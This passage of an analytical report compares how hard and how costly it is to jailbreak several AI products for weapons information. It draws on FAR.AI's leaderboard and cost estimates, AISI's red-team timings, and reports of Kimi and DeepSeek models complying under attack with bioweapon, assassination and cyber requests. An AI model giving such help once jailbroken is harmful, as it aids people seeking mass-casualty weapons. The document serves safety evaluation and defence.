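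The cost of finding a universal jailbreak shows this difference. If each attack costs $2 to test, a tester who spends $200 on each model finds five universal jailbreaks on the second, at an average of $40 each, and none on the first. FAR.AI calculated its headline figures this way, so its $58 average for Grok 4.5 implies a total of roughly $3,700 for 63 jailbreaks.

A simple average has its own weakness, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and many of the 63 may be near-copies of each other. *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore includes a second estimate, which can be written as

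cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × n × r.

Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the share of attacks that pass a quick screening on eight requests. Confirming that a passing attack is reliable takes 103 attempts in total. n is the average number of attacks the attacker has to try, and r is a correction for near-copies, which is 1 if all the successful attacks are distinct and higher if they overlap.

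For example, if an attempt costs 2 cents and a tenth of attacks pass the screening, each attack takes 17.5 attempts on average, which costs 35 cents. If the attacker has to work through 50 attacks and the correction is 1.2, the total cost is $21.

By this estimate, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology on either product. The median cost for Grok 4.5 ranged from $120 to $925 under different assumptions about screening, but the products' ranking by cost stayed the same. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts, which also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

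FAR.AI calculated the $14,000 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differently because it found no universal jailbreak on either product. The figure is the lowest average cost of finding one that is consistent with that result at 95% confidence. A longer search without success would have produced a higher figure, so the $14,000 partly reflects the size of the test. The figure is also the same for both products, so it can't show which is stronger. A lucky attacker could spend much less than the average. If the true average were $14,000, someone who spent $1,400 would have about a 10% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

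FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less careful in places than the technical report. According to the post, $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain. This seems to conflict with the technical report, in which no attack was universal in biology on that product.

None of these costs measures uplift. FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were accurate, and relies partly on Zhu and colleagues' finding that strong models keep most of their ability when jailbroken. The ranking also ignores harmless requests that a product wrongly blocks, so a product that refused everything would come first. This matters for Fable 5, which still blocked almost all biology when FAR.AI tested it in mid-July. That test can't show how well the narrower classifier Anthropic introduced in August resists the same attacks.

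### Why a weakness can stop at the product

Similar representations help jailbreaks transfer between models, but the same 1,500 attacks had very different results on these four products. The products' filters probably explain part of the difference. FAR.AI recorded how often products blocked direct requests before the model wrote anything, and the table compares those rates with the results of random search.

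| Product | Biological requests blocked | Universal jailbreak in biology? | Chemical requests blocked | Universal jailbreak in chemistry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | No | 100% | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | No | 1% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | No | 1% | Yes |
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | No | 39% | Yes |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most informative case because the same model was tested with the same attacks in biology and chemistry. Google's product blocked nearly all the direct biology requests but hardly any of the direct chemistry requests, and an attack became universal only in chemistry. The filter probably stopped some biology attacks that the model itself would have answered.

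Filters on direct requests can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only 1% of the chemistry requests in advance, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in chemistry. OpenAI may have trained the model better, or it may use other checks that these blocking rates don't measure.

Two models can therefore share a weakness that affects only one of the products built on them. For example, two restaurants might use assistants that both reveal a secret soup recipe when asked to include it in a play. If one restaurant checks every reply and blocks any that contain its recipe, only the other restaurant reveals its recipe.

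*AI Security Leaderboard* describes some techniques that still transferred between products, raising success rates on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every domain. The effect of other techniques varied. FAR.AI doesn't publicly identify the most effective techniques, so its results don't show how well nested fiction works on its own.

A product's weaknesses can also change quickly. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but found a similar or greater number on the newer version in every other domain. F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, ranks models on their resistance to general jailbreaks. It scored Grok 4.3 at 70.28 and Grok 4.5 at 45.20, the lowest score in its August ranking. F5 Labs' later, undated *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, with a score of 93.31 at its high setting. F5 doesn't focus on weapons topics,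 but the change is large enough that FAR.AI's July result may no longer describe SpaceXAI's products.

### A minimum standard for every company

FAR.AI argues for a common minimum, which it calls the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, because an attacker who fails on one product can try another. If all four products could give the same dangerous help, an attacker would need only the one that costs $58 to break, however much Anthropic and OpenAI spend on their safeguards.

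Version 1.0 lists the 67 techniques and describes ways to combine them. A product meets the standard if no known or easily discovered attack of these kinds can reliably get practical help with CBRN weapons, explosives or cyberattacks. FAR.AI doesn't claim that products meeting the standard are secure, because the list leaves out adaptive attacks and many other methods. Failing is more informative, since it means the product is vulnerable to attacks that other companies already stop.

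The technical report recommends several layers of defence that companies have described publicly. Developers can use filters and activation probes, monitor the model's reasoning before it answers, and train it so that a user's instructions can't override the developer's. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

FAR.AI argues that a company can meet the standard simply by adopting these methods. This may be too optimistic, because FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, and companies keep some details of their classifiers secret. A fixed list also encourages developers to train against the listed attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. FAR.AI plans to revise the list and has kept some of its attacks private, which should reduce this problem.

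The argument about the least protected product also assumes that this product is capable enough to give dangerous help. If the most dangerous help comes only from the best-protected models, their safeguards still matter, at least until less protected models catch up. AISI calls this interval an "adaptation buffer", which gives governments and others time to prepare.

### What AISI's experts found

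Unlike FAR.AI, AISI's experts searched for new attacks and adapted them to each system. They often worked with the developer, which could then fix what they found. By December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. According to AISI, the jailbroken systems gave prohibited information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. Anthropic similarly found that some jailbreaks only slightly reduce a strong model's ability.

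FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is consistent with AISI's record. Both products came out after the period AISI's report covers, and FAR.AI deliberately used a weaker kind of attack. In February 2026, AISI also announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

AISI measures a system's resistance by the time its experts need to break it. They needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system and more than seven hours in another released six months later, about 40 times as long. They broke the first system with a publicly known attack but had to develop a new one for the second. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

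This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it comes from one pair of systems that AISI chose to compare. The time needed to break a system also depends on what the experts already know. If someone published the new attack, the second system might also take ten minutes to break, unless the developer had fixed the fault. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on AISI's jailbreaking team, described expert time as a rough measure that the team hoped to replace.

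FAR.AI's $14,000 is the cost of one kind of search, and other kinds of attack may cost less. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, for example, seven hours of expert work costs $700. The two figures come from different systems, so they don't show that anyone could break Fable 5 for $700.

The improvement was also uneven. Recent models from different companies took between about 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. Davies described one model that took about five hours on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. FAR.AI found a similar pattern the following year in two of the four products it tested, where biology was much better protected than chemistry or nuclear topics. A good result on biology therefore doesn't show that a model is well protected on the rest of CBRN.

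AISI found little sign that more capable models are harder to fool. It compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). The competition covered many kinds of misuse by AI agents, so the relationship could be different for weapons questions.

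AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them. Its comparison between systems can't prove this, because AISI doesn't report how much each company spent. But the conclusion fits FAR.AI's results, in which the two companies with the longest record of layered defences did best. If AISI is right, a company can't expect its next model to be safer just because it is more capable. A more capable model also gives an attacker more help once a jailbreak succeeds, so the public is less protected even if the model is just as hard to jailbreak.

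### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the surrounding safeguards and train it to stop refusing. AISI found that such models took much less time to break than well-defended commercial products.

The models also tend to fail badly before anyone changes their weights. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, found attack success rates of 98% to 100% on CBRN, cyber and terrorism topics. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged, which shows direct transfer from one version to the next. The developer could have caught this by testing the known attack before release.

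A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong reports a test of one undisclosed prompt on 23 models. The prompt transferred widely, with near-total success on several open models, but it never worked on recent Anthropic models. As with Claude Opus 4 in the Enkrypt AI study, the result doesn't establish whether the Anthropic models themselves resisted the prompt or filters around them blocked it.

In September 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, had jailbroken two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. In July, Mindgard had got both to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. According to *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, Mint's summary of the BBC report, the models also offered recommendations and further ideas of their own. Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information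 would work, so the case is evidence that the models complied, but not that their answers would help someone carry out an attack.

According to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again about a week later and published a blog post on 12 September. Moonshot reportedly replied only after the BBC had asked it for comment. It told Mindgard that its model generally had a high refusal rate for such requests in internal tests, and told the BBC that it welcomed outside testing.

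Moonshot's answer may be true, but a model can refuse nearly every direct request and still fail under a jailbreak. FAR.AI found this in a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with up to 99.4% under attack (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). The model was vulnerable in every domain they tested, including chemical and biological weapons.

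How much these failures matter depends partly on how capable the models are. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities and reported the results through NIST, the US standards agency. The model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Its safeguards still didn't stop it from helping to develop software exploits. The evaluation didn't cover CBRN, where the gap between open and closed models could be larger or smaller.

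Such gaps may not last long. AISI, using outside data up to 2025, estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. If a closed model becomes able to give dangerous help on a weapons topic, an open model with the same ability could follow within a year. Strong safeguards on the closed model would delay wide access to that help but not prevent it.

The most durable safeguard for an open-weight model may be to limit what it can do. AISI cites early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while leaving useful ones intact, though it isn't clear how precisely this works. When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it announced that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities and planned to publish the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking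 ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If the reduction is real and hard to reverse, a jailbreak would give an attacker less help with hacking even when the model complies. The announcement concerned hacking, so it offers no such reassurance about biological or chemical weapons.
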